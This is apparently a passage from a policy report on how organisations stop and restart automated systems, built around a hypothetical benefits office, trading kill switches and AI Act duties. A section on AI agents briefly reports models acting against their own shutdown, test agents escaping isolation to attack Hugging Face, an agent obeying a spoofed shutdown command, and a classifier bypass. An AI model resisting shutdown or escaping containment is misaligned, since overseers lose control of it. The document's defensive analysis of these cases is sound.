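A safe state also has to last. On 5 July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. As Perez describes the accident, the engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes that a running locomotive kept under pressure. When the locomotive caught fire that night, firefighters shut it down, as the railway's instructions directed. The air leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and the derailment and fire killed 47 people. The parked train was safe only while the engine ran, and somebody else had good reason to switch it off. A benefits service has a similar weakness if "paused"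 is a setting that disappears when technicians restart the server.

### Cutting the power or halting in order

The international standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop for industrial machines. A category 0 stop removes the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then removes the power. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to a controlled halt but leaves the power on, for instance so that a robot arm can hold its position.

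The difference matters for software too. Suppose the benefits office cuts off its payment program after the program has sent 600 of a night's 1,000 payments but before it has recorded which ones. Running the list again would pay 600 people twice, and abandoning it would leave 400 people unpaid. A controlled halt would let the program finish the list or record exactly where it stopped.

For most faults in a benefits service, something like a category 2 stop seems best. The software stops deciding, but reviewers can still open the files, read the logs and order payments by hand. Cutting everything off at once makes sense when each further minute of operation does more damage than a messy halt would.

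Some problems need only a pause. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, distinguishes an emergency stop from an intervention, which changes what an automated system does for a limited time and then lets it resume. One of his examples is a driver who pauses a self-parking car while small children walk past. In his scheme, the system resumes automatically after a set time or event, so nobody can forget to switch it back on. This works for the car because the children are visibly gone. Automatic resumption would be dangerous after a faulty benefits update because the fault will still be there when the time runs out, so a hold on benefit decisions should stay in place until a person lifts it.

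### Escalators, chemical plants, railways and AI agents

Perez compares four settings where people have to stop something that is running. The simplest is an escalator, where anyone nearby can see the danger and may press the button, and stopping is usually safe. Yet in February 2026, riders at Davis station near Boston walked past Steven McCluskey for more than 20 minutes while an escalator held him by his clothing. Nobody pressed the marked button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. The first incident shows that a working button is not enough, though two incidents cannot prove that the campaign made the difference.

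A chemical plant is harder to stop because stopping it can cause an accident. The running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive materials under control, and an abrupt halt may release them. Trained operators therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order. An automatic system of sensors and valves takes over if a reading crosses a limit. Engineers commonly design this system so that a loss of power or signal moves the plant towards its safe state. The system can also fail or be attacked. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware written to reprogram its safety controllers.

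Stopping one train on a railway endangers others. The Metropolitan Railway's rule book of 1898 told the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and fix small explosive charges to the rail. A driver who ran over one had to stop. If no further signal followed, the driver had to treat the silence as a warning of danger. Offices that share data need a similar rule. If a housing department receives the benefits office's decisions every night and one night receives nothing, it should assume that the service has stopped, not that everyone has lost their entitlement.

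Railways also show that people who raise an alarm need an answer. Between stations, a passenger alarm on a modern train alerts the driver, who may carry on to the next platform so that passengers can get out safely. At Holland Park on the London Underground in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage used the alarm. It worked as designed, but nobody had told them this, and they noticed little or no response and climbed out onto the track.

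The railway and the chemical plant are hard to stop for different reasons, so Perez does not rank the railway above the plant. AI agents, the fourth setting, can combine both difficulties. The order in which parts are shut down may matter, as in a plant, and the effects may spread through systems that belong to other people, as on a railway. Different companies often control the model, the servers and the tools, so none of them can stop the whole system alone. Unlike an escalator or a train, an agent may also take steps that work against the stop.

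### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A much simpler system can be just as hard to stop if nobody has planned how to stop it. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a software error. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the events of that morning in detail. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

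The error began in one of Knight's order routers, which split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. From 27 July Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers to prepare for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started on 1 August. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function.

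A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. When trading opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which no longer had its counter and so kept sending orders that the market had already filled. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of roughly $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning.

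At 8:01 that morning, an internal system began sending e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived.

After the opening, senior staff saw a large position growing in an account that had a limit of $2 million. The limit was not connected to the router, so exceeding it did not block any orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the growing position came from.

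Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. New orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too, and the losses grew faster. Going back to the earlier version was less cautious than it seemed, because nobody had tested how that version would react to the reused flag.

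Knight lost an average of about $10 million for each minute of trading. If the loss had built up evenly, which it probably did not, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have saved the firm about $400 million. Knight had no procedure for halting the router and no guidance on when to disconnect it. One trading group elsewhere in the firm had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit, so Knight knew how to build such a control.

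Knight had also had a recent reason to look for gaps, having lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 after a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market. According to the SEC, it made changes to prevent that particular mistake but did not ask whether other systems could send bad orders.

### Stop rules for trading firms

Knight was already subject to the American market access rule, which the SEC had adopted in 2010. Brokers with direct access to an exchange must have controls that block an order if it would take the firm past a preset financial limit. The controls must also catch orders that appear to be duplicates or to have the wrong price or size. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. Knight's chief executive had instead certified that the firm had "processes" to comply, a drafting error he did not notice. Knight paid $12 million to settle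 the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

The rule relies mainly on automatic blocks, which suits a market where a person may need several minutes to understand what is happening. The EU also requires an emergency control. Under *Article 12 Kill functionality*, part of an EU regulation that Britain has kept, an investment firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. It must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client was responsible for each order. This would have helped Knight's staff, who could not tell where their positions had come from. ESMA (2017), the EU's securities markets regulator, considers the control essential, particularly when an algorithm behaves unexpectedly.

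A firm whose systems have failed may be unable to cancel its orders, so exchanges must be able to cancel them too. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, in the handbook of the FCA, the British financial regulator, lists when a venue must use its own kill function, including when a member asks because it is technically unable to delete its orders, when there are erroneous duplicate orders, and when the market operator or the regulator has started a suspension.

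Kill functionality alone would not have saved Knight. It cancels orders that are still waiting, but most of the damage came from millions of trades that had already gone through. It also does not switch off the program that sends the orders, so a faulty router could keep sending more. A firm needs to block new orders as well as cancel waiting ones.

A benefits office could copy much of this. It could hold back every decision it has not yet sent, and label each one with the software version used to make it. The bank or government department that pays out the money could also have the means to stop payments if the office's own controls fail. The office would still have to find and undo the decisions that had already reached claimants.

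### Stopping an AI agent from outside

Suppose the benefits office replaces its second program with an AI agent that reads claimants' documents, requests information from other departments, updates files and orders payments. Telling the agent to stop may not work, because the model processes the instruction as one more input and may misread it or give it too little weight. In tests, some models have acted against their own shutdown, although the tests were artificial and cannot show how common this would be in ordinary use.

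Perez identifies a better place to intervene, in the conventional software that carries out a model's requests. A model produces only text, such as a request to send an e-mail or pay a claimant. Software with access to the e-mail account or payment system has to carry out the request, using credentials (passwords or digital keys). If the office cancels those credentials, the request fails whatever the model produces. The preamble to the AI Act similarly calls for built-in constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself".

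Cancelling an agent's access works only if the agent cannot restore it. The agent should not have permission to create accounts, issue keys, change its own permissions or restart itself. It also needs its own account, because cancelling a login it shared with the clerks would stop them as well, just when the office needs them to take over.

The office could also give the agent keys that expire after, say, an hour unless another system renews them. The agent would then stop if nobody did anything, which is useful at night when few staff are on duty. Perez discusses a similar proposal for the processors that run AI models, which would work only while somebody kept renewing their authorisation. But a failure in the renewal system would halt a healthy service, so the office would need a safe state for that case too.

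Cancelling the keys does not stop work the agent has already handed over, such as a scheduled batch of letters or a request for another department to close a claim. The office needs a list of these instructions so that it can cancel them one by one. It should save the agent's logs before shutting anything else down, because cutting the power can corrupt the records that show what the agent did.

An agent can also stop too readily. Perez describes one that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges on the orders of a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. A system outside the agent should therefore check who is giving the command and whether that person is allowed to give it.

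An organisation whose systems an agent acts on may be able to stop the agent without knowing whose it is. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, detected and stopped an intrusion into its systems without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later. A department that accepts requests from the benefits office's agent should likewise be able to refuse them without waiting for the office to act.

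### Keeping claims moving during a stop

The fallback is the people, procedures or earlier software used to run the service during a stop. The benefits office's main fallback is its reviewers, who have time for 2,000 full reviews a week. If the office stops everything, the other 8,000 claims that arrive each week have to wait.

It could instead hold only the 1,500 recommendations to refuse or reduce a benefit and let the software continue with the rest. The reviewers can check all of these with 125 hours to spare, so nobody has to wait long.

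| Each week | Full stop | Hold on adverse decisions only |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the software decides | 0 | 8,500 |
| Claims the reviewers decide | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Reviewers' hours used | 500 | 375 |
| Claims added to the backlog | 8,000 | 0 |

About 85% of claims normally end in the claimant's favour, so a full stop would delay some 6,800 favourable decisions a week. Holding only the adverse decisions would let the reviewers catch the faulty update's 300 wrong decisions a week without delaying the favourable ones. A full stop is right if the fault also affects favourable decisions, for example by sending payments to the wrong bank accounts. It is also right if nobody yet knows what the fault affects, at least until someone finds out by checking a sample of cases.

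The backlog from a full stop lasts longer than the stop itself. After a one-week stop, the software could work through the 8,000 waiting claims quickly, but it would recommend refusing or reducing about 1,200 of them. Reviewing those would take 300 hours, and the reviewers have only 125 spare hours a week, so they would need nearly two and a half weeks to catch up.

The office may not control when the stop happens. Anthropic restored access to its two withdrawn models in stages, finishing on 1 July, 19 days after the government's order. An office that relied on one of them without a substitute could have built up a backlog of about 20,000 claims.

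These figures may also be too optimistic. Fifteen minutes is the time for a full review of a case the software has already prepared. If deciding a claim from the beginning takes 30 minutes, the reviewers can decide only 1,000 a week and 9,000 have to wait. The office should then first decide the claims of people who have no other income.

If an update is faulty, returning to the previous version of the software could restore the service within minutes. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, recommends but does not require a plan for this. Microsoft's internal AI standard also covers how long the earlier version takes to reach every place where the system runs. At Knight, part of the trouble was that different servers were running different code.

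Before relying on an earlier version, the office needs to test it with current data and law. A version from March may apply last year's benefit rates in April. Going back to an earlier version helps only if the fault is in the new software. HMRC's travel records would have been just as misleading with any version. If the model belongs to a supplier, the old version may no longer exist.

The office could make provisional payments while people wait and settle the exact amount later. If a full stop delays 8,000 people's claims, paying each of them £60 a week would cost £480,000 a week. At the usual rate, 1,200 of them would have had their claims refused or reduced. Even if all 1,200 were entitled to nothing, £408,000 a week would still go to people who were owed money and £72,000 to people who were not. That £72,000 seems a reasonable price for keeping 6,800 households from going without.

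The office would need a legal power to pay before deciding a claim, which not every benefit provides. It would also need to decide in advance whether to ask for the money back. Otherwise, claimants who have already spent a provisional payment on food could owe a debt caused by the office's own failure. Continuing the old payment serves the same purpose for people whose benefit the software proposed to reduce, and it needs no new calculation.

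**Manual skill.** Both the full stop and the partial hold assume that reviewers can decide a claim properly without the software. Reviewers who only check recommendations may lose that ability, much as pilots can lose the ability to fly by hand. It is unclear how quickly this happens in benefits work, but staff turnover alone could leave the office, after a few years, with nobody who had ever worked out a claim from the beginning.

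Herrmann argues that intervening in an automated system can help people develop their abilities. In one of his examples, a plant operator who has a spare pump ready ignores a warning that a pump is about to fail, to find out how reliable the warnings are. Reviewers could practise with less risk by deciding some claims before they see the software's recommendation. The office's 500 hours correspond to about 14 full-time reviewers. If each decided three claims a week this way, the practice would take about 10 of the 125 spare hours, or 21 if each claim needed half an hour.

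## Deciding when to stop and when to restart

A reviewer who works out a few claims by herself each week may be the first to notice that the software has started getting them wrong. If the office has not decided in advance what to do next, she will probably mention it to a manager, the manager will want to see more cases, and the office will keep sending out refusals in the meantime.

Perez asks four questions about any arrangement for stopping something: what people can interrupt, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts. The benefits office answered the first when it built its controls. It still has to answer the other three and decide who may object to a stop and who may end one. Its rules might look like this.

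| Decision | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Hold one case | Any reviewer, whenever she doubts the result |
| Hold all refusals and reductions | Any reviewer until the end of the next working day, if she finds the same error in three cases; the responsible person or her deputy for longer |
| Hold them automatically | The software does this if the weekly check finds too many errors |
| Stop everything | The responsible person or her deputy, if the fault may affect favourable decisions or payments, or if nobody knows what it affects |
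| Object to a stop | Any manager, in writing; the stop continues until the chief executive decides, within two working days |
| Restart | The responsible person, in writing |

The table divides powers among people in different positions because they see different things. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people who correct single outputs as they appear from people who watch combined figures over days or weeks. A reviewer can see that a payslip contradicts a refusal, but only someone with the week's totals can see that the error rate has tripled.

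### Whose warning counts

American rules for offshore oil and gas, in Part 250 of Title 30 of the Code of Federal Regulations, require an operator to give everyone on a facility the authority to stop work that creates an imminent danger of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. The operator must also protect them from reprisals. The government added this requirement in 2013, three years after the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers. Anyone told to stop must comply at once, and the person in charge of the work must make sure that it stops safely. Work may restart only after the person with "ultimate work authority" on the facility decides that the danger has passed, and the operator must document that decision.

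California's rule for oil refineries is narrower. As Perez describes it, any employee may recommend a shutdown, but only the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. This makes sense because shutting down a refinery abruptly can itself cause an accident.

A benefits office could use both models. Holding refusals for a day does little harm, so any reviewer can have that power. A full stop delays thousands of payments, so reviewers should be able to recommend but not order one. The offshore threshold of imminent danger would be too high for either, because a wrong refusal rarely threatens anyone's life. Under a rule like this, the New Zealand staff member who queried the pensioners' suspensions in April 2026 could have held them herself, and somebody senior would have had to respond by the next day.

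People outside the office may notice a fault before the staff do. An advice charity that sees ten similar refusals in a week has better evidence than a reviewer who has seen one. Perez finds that AI laws give outsiders very little influence over whether a system is stopped. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, anyone may complain to the national regulator for such systems, called a market surveillance authority, but the regulator only has to take the complaint into account. The office could do better by treating three credible complaints about the same error like three cases found by a reviewer.

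People do not always use their authority to stop. Pilots must abandon a landing if their approach is unstable, but they do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches, according to a Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites. In 2014, staff at DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, attributed high-pressure alarms to a familiar condensation problem, and a toxic gas killed four workers. An automatic hold guards against this tendency to carry on, because the responsible person must then give a reason for releasing the refusals rather than for stopping them.

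Anyone whose work a stop disrupts needs a way to object. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the US Department of the Interior halted deepwater drilling for six months. A federal judge blocked the order because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department replaced the order with another that had the same effect. Perez reports that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A stop is easier to defend if the person who orders it records which decisions it covers and why.

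A stop should stay in force while an objection is considered, because otherwise anyone could keep the software running by objecting. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, takes this approach. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI system after a serious incident. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and would get an answer within five days, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime.

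### The duty to suspend under the AI Act

According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, Article 26(5) of the AI Act requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems on the basis of the provider's instructions. If a deployer has "reason to consider" that using a system as instructed may present a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend that use. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay.

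As written, this duty is fairly strong. The deployer does not have to prove that the system is faulty, and it cannot wait for the provider or a regulator to act. Like the stop-button rule, the duty will not apply to benefits systems until December 2027.

But the article leaves most of the decision open. It does not specify who inside the deployer decides, how many wrong refusals would give the deployer reason to consider that there is a risk, whether holding part of the output counts as suspending use, or what must happen before use resumes. Some of this vagueness is unavoidable, because one number could hardly suit both a recruitment tool and a medical device. However, a deployer without its own written rule can keep finding reasons to wait.

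Perez calls this a self-judging trigger, because the organisation that would have to stop also decides whether it must. He adds that the deployer monitors the system by following the provider's instructions, and has no independent way to find risks those instructions miss. This may be too pessimistic for a benefits office, which can check a sample of decisions against the law without knowing how the model works. His stronger objection is that a deployer that finds a serious fault suspends only its own use of the system, and has no say in whether other offices keep using it.

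### What stopped harmful AI systems

Perez also studied how often anyone stops an AI system that is causing harm. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by a non-profit, as it stood in May 2026. He set aside 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently coded the other 1,400 for whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been possible. Perez settled some disagreements himself and the rest by rules he had registered before applying them to the whole set. He excluded 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

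In 972 of these incidents, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. This is partly because the definition used here does not count withdrawing a system after the harm is complete as a stop. In 2016, for instance, a security robot knocked into a small child at a California shopping mall and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the incident counts as one without a stop.

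| Incidents in which nothing stopped the system | Number |
|---|---|
| Somebody could have stopped it but did not | 340 |
| A stop was possible, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to carry it out or require it | 506 |
| A stop was possible, but the technical means did not exist | 126 |

Most stops came from decisions by a company, a regulator or a court. Only 32 of the 241 came from a technical cutoff inside the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was authority in 92% of the cases of economic harm and only 20% of those of physical harm. For AI agents and other systems that acted with little supervision, it was 14%, though that figure rests on just 35 incidents. A benefits office therefore probably has more reason to worry about authority than about technical cutoffs, at least until it hands the work to an agent.

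The finding about authority is not very secure, because it relies heavily on one rule. Perez's rules automatically counted deepfakes and similar content spread through online platforms as missing authority, because the law imposed no adequate duty to remove them. Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 missing-authority cases. Without those, missing authority would still be the more common gap, but only by 175 cases to 126. Someone who thinks the main obstacle is that platforms cannot reliably detect such content would count many of the 331 as technical gaps.

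Language models let Perez code the whole set and keep a written reason for every judgement, but they also introduced errors. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, and on whether a stop would have been possible in 60%. He also checked 24 difficult cases in which both models had agreed and changed the coding in five, which suggests that models from rival companies can make the same mistake. The database also underrepresents stops that prevent harm, because they seldom make the news. The study is good evidence that many harmful systems keep running, but it does not measure how often attempts to stop AI fail.

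Perez then surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping, and only three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to a system while it is running. None sets out when a stopped system may resume. He left out laws for particular industries, such as the rules on kill functions for trading firms. Organisations that use AI in less regulated fields will mostly have to write their own rules for stopping and restarting.

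### Two stops in 2026

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a June order that barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and it led the company to withdraw both models from everyone. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), an American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

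Fable 5, the public version, used programs called classifiers to divert requests about subjects such as hacking and biology to a weaker model. The government had learned of a way around the classifiers, but its letter gave no details of the national security concern. Anthropic complied but objected that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities.

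Restoring access was more orderly than withdrawing it. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the method, the government checked the classifier, and access came back in stages. But Perez finds no statute that required these steps, so a customer that depended on the models could not have looked up what Anthropic had to prove or who would decide whether it had.

Hugging Face did not need an order from anyone to stop the intrusion by OpenAI's agents in July. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. Some 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. Its security team, assisted by its own AI agents, detected the activity and blocked it. The company had clear authority to act because it owned the systems, and it had enough evidence because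 the agents were unauthorized no matter who had sent them.

However, Hugging Face could protect only itself. It could not switch off agents that another company was running, and it did not know which company to call.

The two cases suggest that a stop needs less evidence than a restart. Hugging Face acted without knowing the source or the motive, but Anthropic had to show that a particular weakness was gone before a restart. A benefits office can pause refusals before it knows why they are wrong. At Knight Capital, by contrast, technicians searched for the cause while the router kept trading.

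### Setting a trigger

Unlike an intruder in a computer system, a wrong benefit decision is not unusual in itself, because the office makes 100 of them in a normal week. The office needs a trigger that can distinguish a normal week from one with 300 wrong decisions.

Suppose experienced reviewers spend 50 hours each week fully checking 200 decisions chosen at random from the 10,000. They should find about 2 errors in a normal week and 6 after the faulty update. The actual number will vary by chance, and the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of uncommon events, can be used to calculate how often it will reach a given level.

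| Decisions checked each week | Errors expected normally | Errors expected after the fault | Alarm sounds at | False alarms | Fault caught in its first week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 chosen from all decisions | 2 | 6 | 6 | 1.7% of weeks | 55% |
| 200 chosen from all decisions | 2 | 6 | 4 | 14% of weeks | 85% |
| 200 chosen from refusals and reductions | 13 | 40 | 25 | Under 0.3% of weeks | Over 99% |

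With the alarm set at 6 errors, the office would have a false alarm less than once a year but would miss the fault in almost half the weeks it was present. Lowering the threshold to 4 would catch the fault more often but cause a false alarm about every seven weeks, which may lead staff to start ignoring real alarms.

Checking only adverse decisions works far better for the same 50 hours. All the errors in this example are among the 1,500 refusals and reductions, so in a sample of 200 from all decisions, about 170 reviews would be of cases without errors. In 200 adverse decisions, reviewers should find about 13 errors normally and 40 after the update, so an alarm set at 25 errors would distinguish the two situations almost every time. Reviewers can also count errors each day instead of waiting until Friday. If they check 40 cases a day, a fault that begins on Monday should set off the alarm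 on Wednesday or Thursday.

This trigger cannot detect a fault that affects only favourable decisions, such as one that underpays people whose claims succeed. The office can spend another 50 of its 125 spare hours checking a random sample of those decisions.

The figures are also correct only if the reviewers find every error. If automation bias makes them miss half, they will find about 20 errors after the update, and an alarm set at 25 will usually not go off. Reviewers should therefore decide each sampled case before they see the software's answer.

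HMRC could have used a simple trigger of this kind. At most 39% of families in its pilot were eligible, compared with the 59% it eventually confirmed as eligible in the full rollout. If HMRC had picked 100 of the first suspended claims at random and followed them up quickly, it could have paused as soon as 50 turned out to be eligible. Reaching 50 would have been unlikely if the rollout had matched the pilot, but very likely at the rate HMRC later confirmed. The sample would have had to be random because eligible families may reply sooner than others.

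Error counts are less useful for an AI agent that can do serious harm in a single step. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that constantly reviewing an agent's actions defeats the purpose of using one, while combined figures may reveal the harm too late. They propose that people set conditions before the agent starts work, such as a level of uncertainty at which it must hand over to a human. The benefits office might require a human decision whenever its agent tried to change a claimant's bank details or order an unusually large payment. Some harm builds up through small steps that each look reasonable. Perez cites an experiment in which a monitor caught about 95% of agents' violations, on average nearly four steps before they happened, though such results may not carry over to a working office.

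### Comparing the harm of stopping and continuing

An alarm does not prove a fault. If a faulty update arrives in one week out of 50, the chance that the fault is real is only about 40% when the random sample reaches 6 errors, because false alarms in the many normal weeks outnumber true ones. The chance is about 90% when the adverse sample reaches 25 errors.

Even the weaker alarm can justify a hold on adverse decisions. The office issues about 300 refusals and reductions each working day, and the fault adds 40 wrong ones to the usual 20. If each wrong decision leaves somebody short of money for four weeks before the office corrects it, one more day of the fault causes 1,120 days of hardship. With a 40% chance that the fault is real, the average is about 450 days. Holding the decisions makes 300 people wait one more day for an answer. The hold is therefore worthwhile even if the office counts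 a day's wait as equal to a day short of money, and the wait is usually much less harmful.

A full stop would also halt the roughly 1,700 favourable decisions the software makes each day, and reviewers working by hand could replace only about 340 of them. The other 1,360 people would each wait at least a day longer for money they are owed. That adds up to at least 1,360 days of delay, more than the 1,120 days of hardship the stop would prevent even if the fault were certain. The hold would prevent the same hardship without that delay. The office should therefore have a separate trigger for a full stop, based on evidence that favourable decisions or payments are going wrong.

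These results depend on how long people wait for a correction. If the office corrected wrong refusals within a week, a day of the fault would cause only 280 days of hardship, and the weaker alarm would no longer clearly justify a hold. The office should also give more weight to faults that affect people with no other income, who could miss the rent during a four-week wait that a family with savings may manage.

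Some faults do not require a stop. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars over Autosteer and fixed them with a software update that added warnings and restrictions. The cars stayed on the road. Fixing a system while it runs can be reasonable if a fix is ready and the remaining risk is small. It would have been a poor choice at Knight, where the first attempt at a fix made the losses grow faster.

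### Conditions for restarting

Claims pile up during a stop and create pressure to restart, often felt most by the people who judge whether restarting is safe. Aviation regulators resist this pressure by making the return to service depend on evidence instead of a date. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, after its second fatal crash, and the American regulator followed two days later. Neither waited for investigators to establish the cause. The American regulator lifted its order in November 2020, after specifying what airlines must do to every aircraft before it flew again. The return also involved software changes and new pilot training.

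The benefits office should normally find the cause of a fault before it restarts the system. Errors that disappear after somebody reinstalls the software may come back with next month's data. But the office doesn't always need to be certain of the cause. In 2013 the American regulator let Boeing 787s fly again with a modified battery system, without waiting for the accident investigation to end. The office needs to understand the fault well enough to explain why the fix should work and to predict which cases the fix will change.

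It can then test that prediction on past cases. A week's hold produces 1,500 adverse recommendations that reviewers have fully checked, and the faulty software got about 300 of them wrong. The corrected version should fix nearly all of the extra 200 errors without introducing errors into the 1,200 correct results. The technicians should not see all of these cases while they work on the fix, or they may produce software that handles these cases but fails on others. Cases from before the update are also worth running, to check that the fix hasn't broken something that used to work.

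Next, the office can let the software resume for a tenth of adverse decisions, about 150 a week, while reviewers decide the other 1,350 as they did during the hold. Reviewers also check each of the 150 within a day or two after it takes effect. This takes the same 375 hours a week as the hold. Reviewers should find about 10 errors in the first week if the fix has worked, and about 30 if it has failed. An alarm set at 19 errors would go off less than 1% of the time if the fix has worked and about 99% of the time if it has failed.

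For the first two months after the full return, the office could check 400 adverse decisions a week instead of 200. This would take 100 of its spare hours, so the sample of favourable decisions would have to shrink for a while. The office can continue to find and compensate the people harmed by the fault after the restart, but before restarting the software it should make sure that the wrong decisions about them will not be used as facts in new ones.

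The responsible person should approve each stage in writing, after hearing from the reviewers as well as the technicians who made the fix. Her approval should state the cause, the test results, the number of errors that would make her stop the service again, and any remaining doubts. If she is not satisfied, the hold continues, even if the technicians have promised a date.

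## Correcting one wrong decision

Stopping a service does not help the people it has already refused. Even in a week with no faulty update and no alarm, the hypothetical benefits office makes 100 wrong decisions. Each claimant affected needs somebody to reopen their file and change the result.

Suppose a claimant has been receiving £80 a week in benefit. The software counts her £700 payslip twice, records monthly earnings of £1,400 and recommends ending her benefit because that is over the £1,000 limit. How much work it takes to correct the mistake depends largely on when somebody notices it.

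### Before and after a decision takes effect

If a reviewer spots the duplicate payslip in time, she rejects the recommendation and the claimant may never hear about it. In Herrmann's scheme, a person can intervene in a single case by rejecting the AI system's result, altering it, or changing the data and letting the system decide again. He distinguishes these from changing how the system decides later cases. A reviewer who deletes the second payslip fixes this claim, but the software may misread the next claimant's payslip in the same way.

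Once the decision takes effect, other people act on it. The payments stop, the claimant may borrow to pay her rent, and the housing department copies the £1,400 figure and cuts her rent support. Staff may also need a specific legal power to change the decision, because it is now official.

### From the challenge to the corrected record

The office first has to recognise that the claimant is challenging the decision. She may telephone, write to the wrong address or fill in a new claim form instead of the appeal form. A sensible rule is to treat any message that gives a reason to doubt a decision as a challenge from the day it arrives, and to give it to a named member of staff.

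The office should then suspend the decision's effects while it checks, which here means continuing to pay £80 a week and warning the housing department that the earnings figure is in dispute. Article 18 of the GDPR contains a limited version of this step. Someone who contests the accuracy of personal data can generally make an organisation restrict its use of the data until it has checked, though there are exceptions and the article does not oblige an agency to keep paying a benefit. People whose benefit ended correctly could keep it for a while by complaining. If the office answers within a week, each unfounded challenge costs it £80.

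The reviewer should be someone who did not approve the first decision, and should start from the payslip instead of the software's summary. A reviewer who checks only whether the software applied the rules correctly to earnings of £1,400 will find that it did, so she also needs to check what the claimant earned. If the office cannot show where a figure came from, it should not rely on that figure.

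If the decision was wrong, the new one should take effect from the date of the old one. Restarting the benefit from today would leave the claimant unpaid for the weeks in between. The office should also explain what went wrong, what it has changed and how she can claim for any losses. She needs reasons just as much when the original decision stands, because she cannot appeal sensibly without them.

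Finally, the office has to send the correction to everyone who copied the error. Article 19 of the GDPR requires an organisation that rectifies personal data to tell each recipient of the data, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The office can do this only if it has kept a list of recipients. It should also ask what they did with the correction, since the housing department might correct the earnings figure without recalculating the rent support.

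The office has little time left for this work. Suppose 200 people challenge a decision each week, half of them rightly, and each challenge takes half an hour. That is 100 hours of work. The weekly samples and the reviewers' practice already use about 110 of the 125 spare hours, which leaves 15. The office would need about three more full-time reviewers to keep the queue of challenges from growing.

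### The legal power to reopen a decision

In countries such as Britain and Australia, an official who has used a statutory power to decide a case often cannot use it again to change the decision. Lawyers call such an official *functus officio*. The rule is useful because someone who wins a pension can plan around it without worrying that the next official will read the file differently, but it can also keep a mistaken decision in place.

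The rule has exceptions. Many statutes expressly let officials revise their decisions, and courts treat some seriously flawed decisions as having no legal effect. In *Bhardwaj* (2002), an Australian tribunal had upheld the cancellation of a student's visa, unaware that he had asked to postpone the hearing because he was ill. It later heard his case and reversed its decision, and the High Court held that it could do so. A clerk may find it hard to judge whether a wrong decision is flawed enough to have no legal effect, and could reasonably hesitate to change it without a clearer power.

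Automation adds uncertainty about who held the power to decide. Perry (2019), a judge of Australia's Federal Court, argues in her speech *iDecide* that a power to delegate decisions to staff does not necessarily extend to software. She wants legislation to authorise automated decisions expressly, and humans to be able to review individual cases. She also finds deeming clauses, which treat a computer's decision as an official's, highly artificial.

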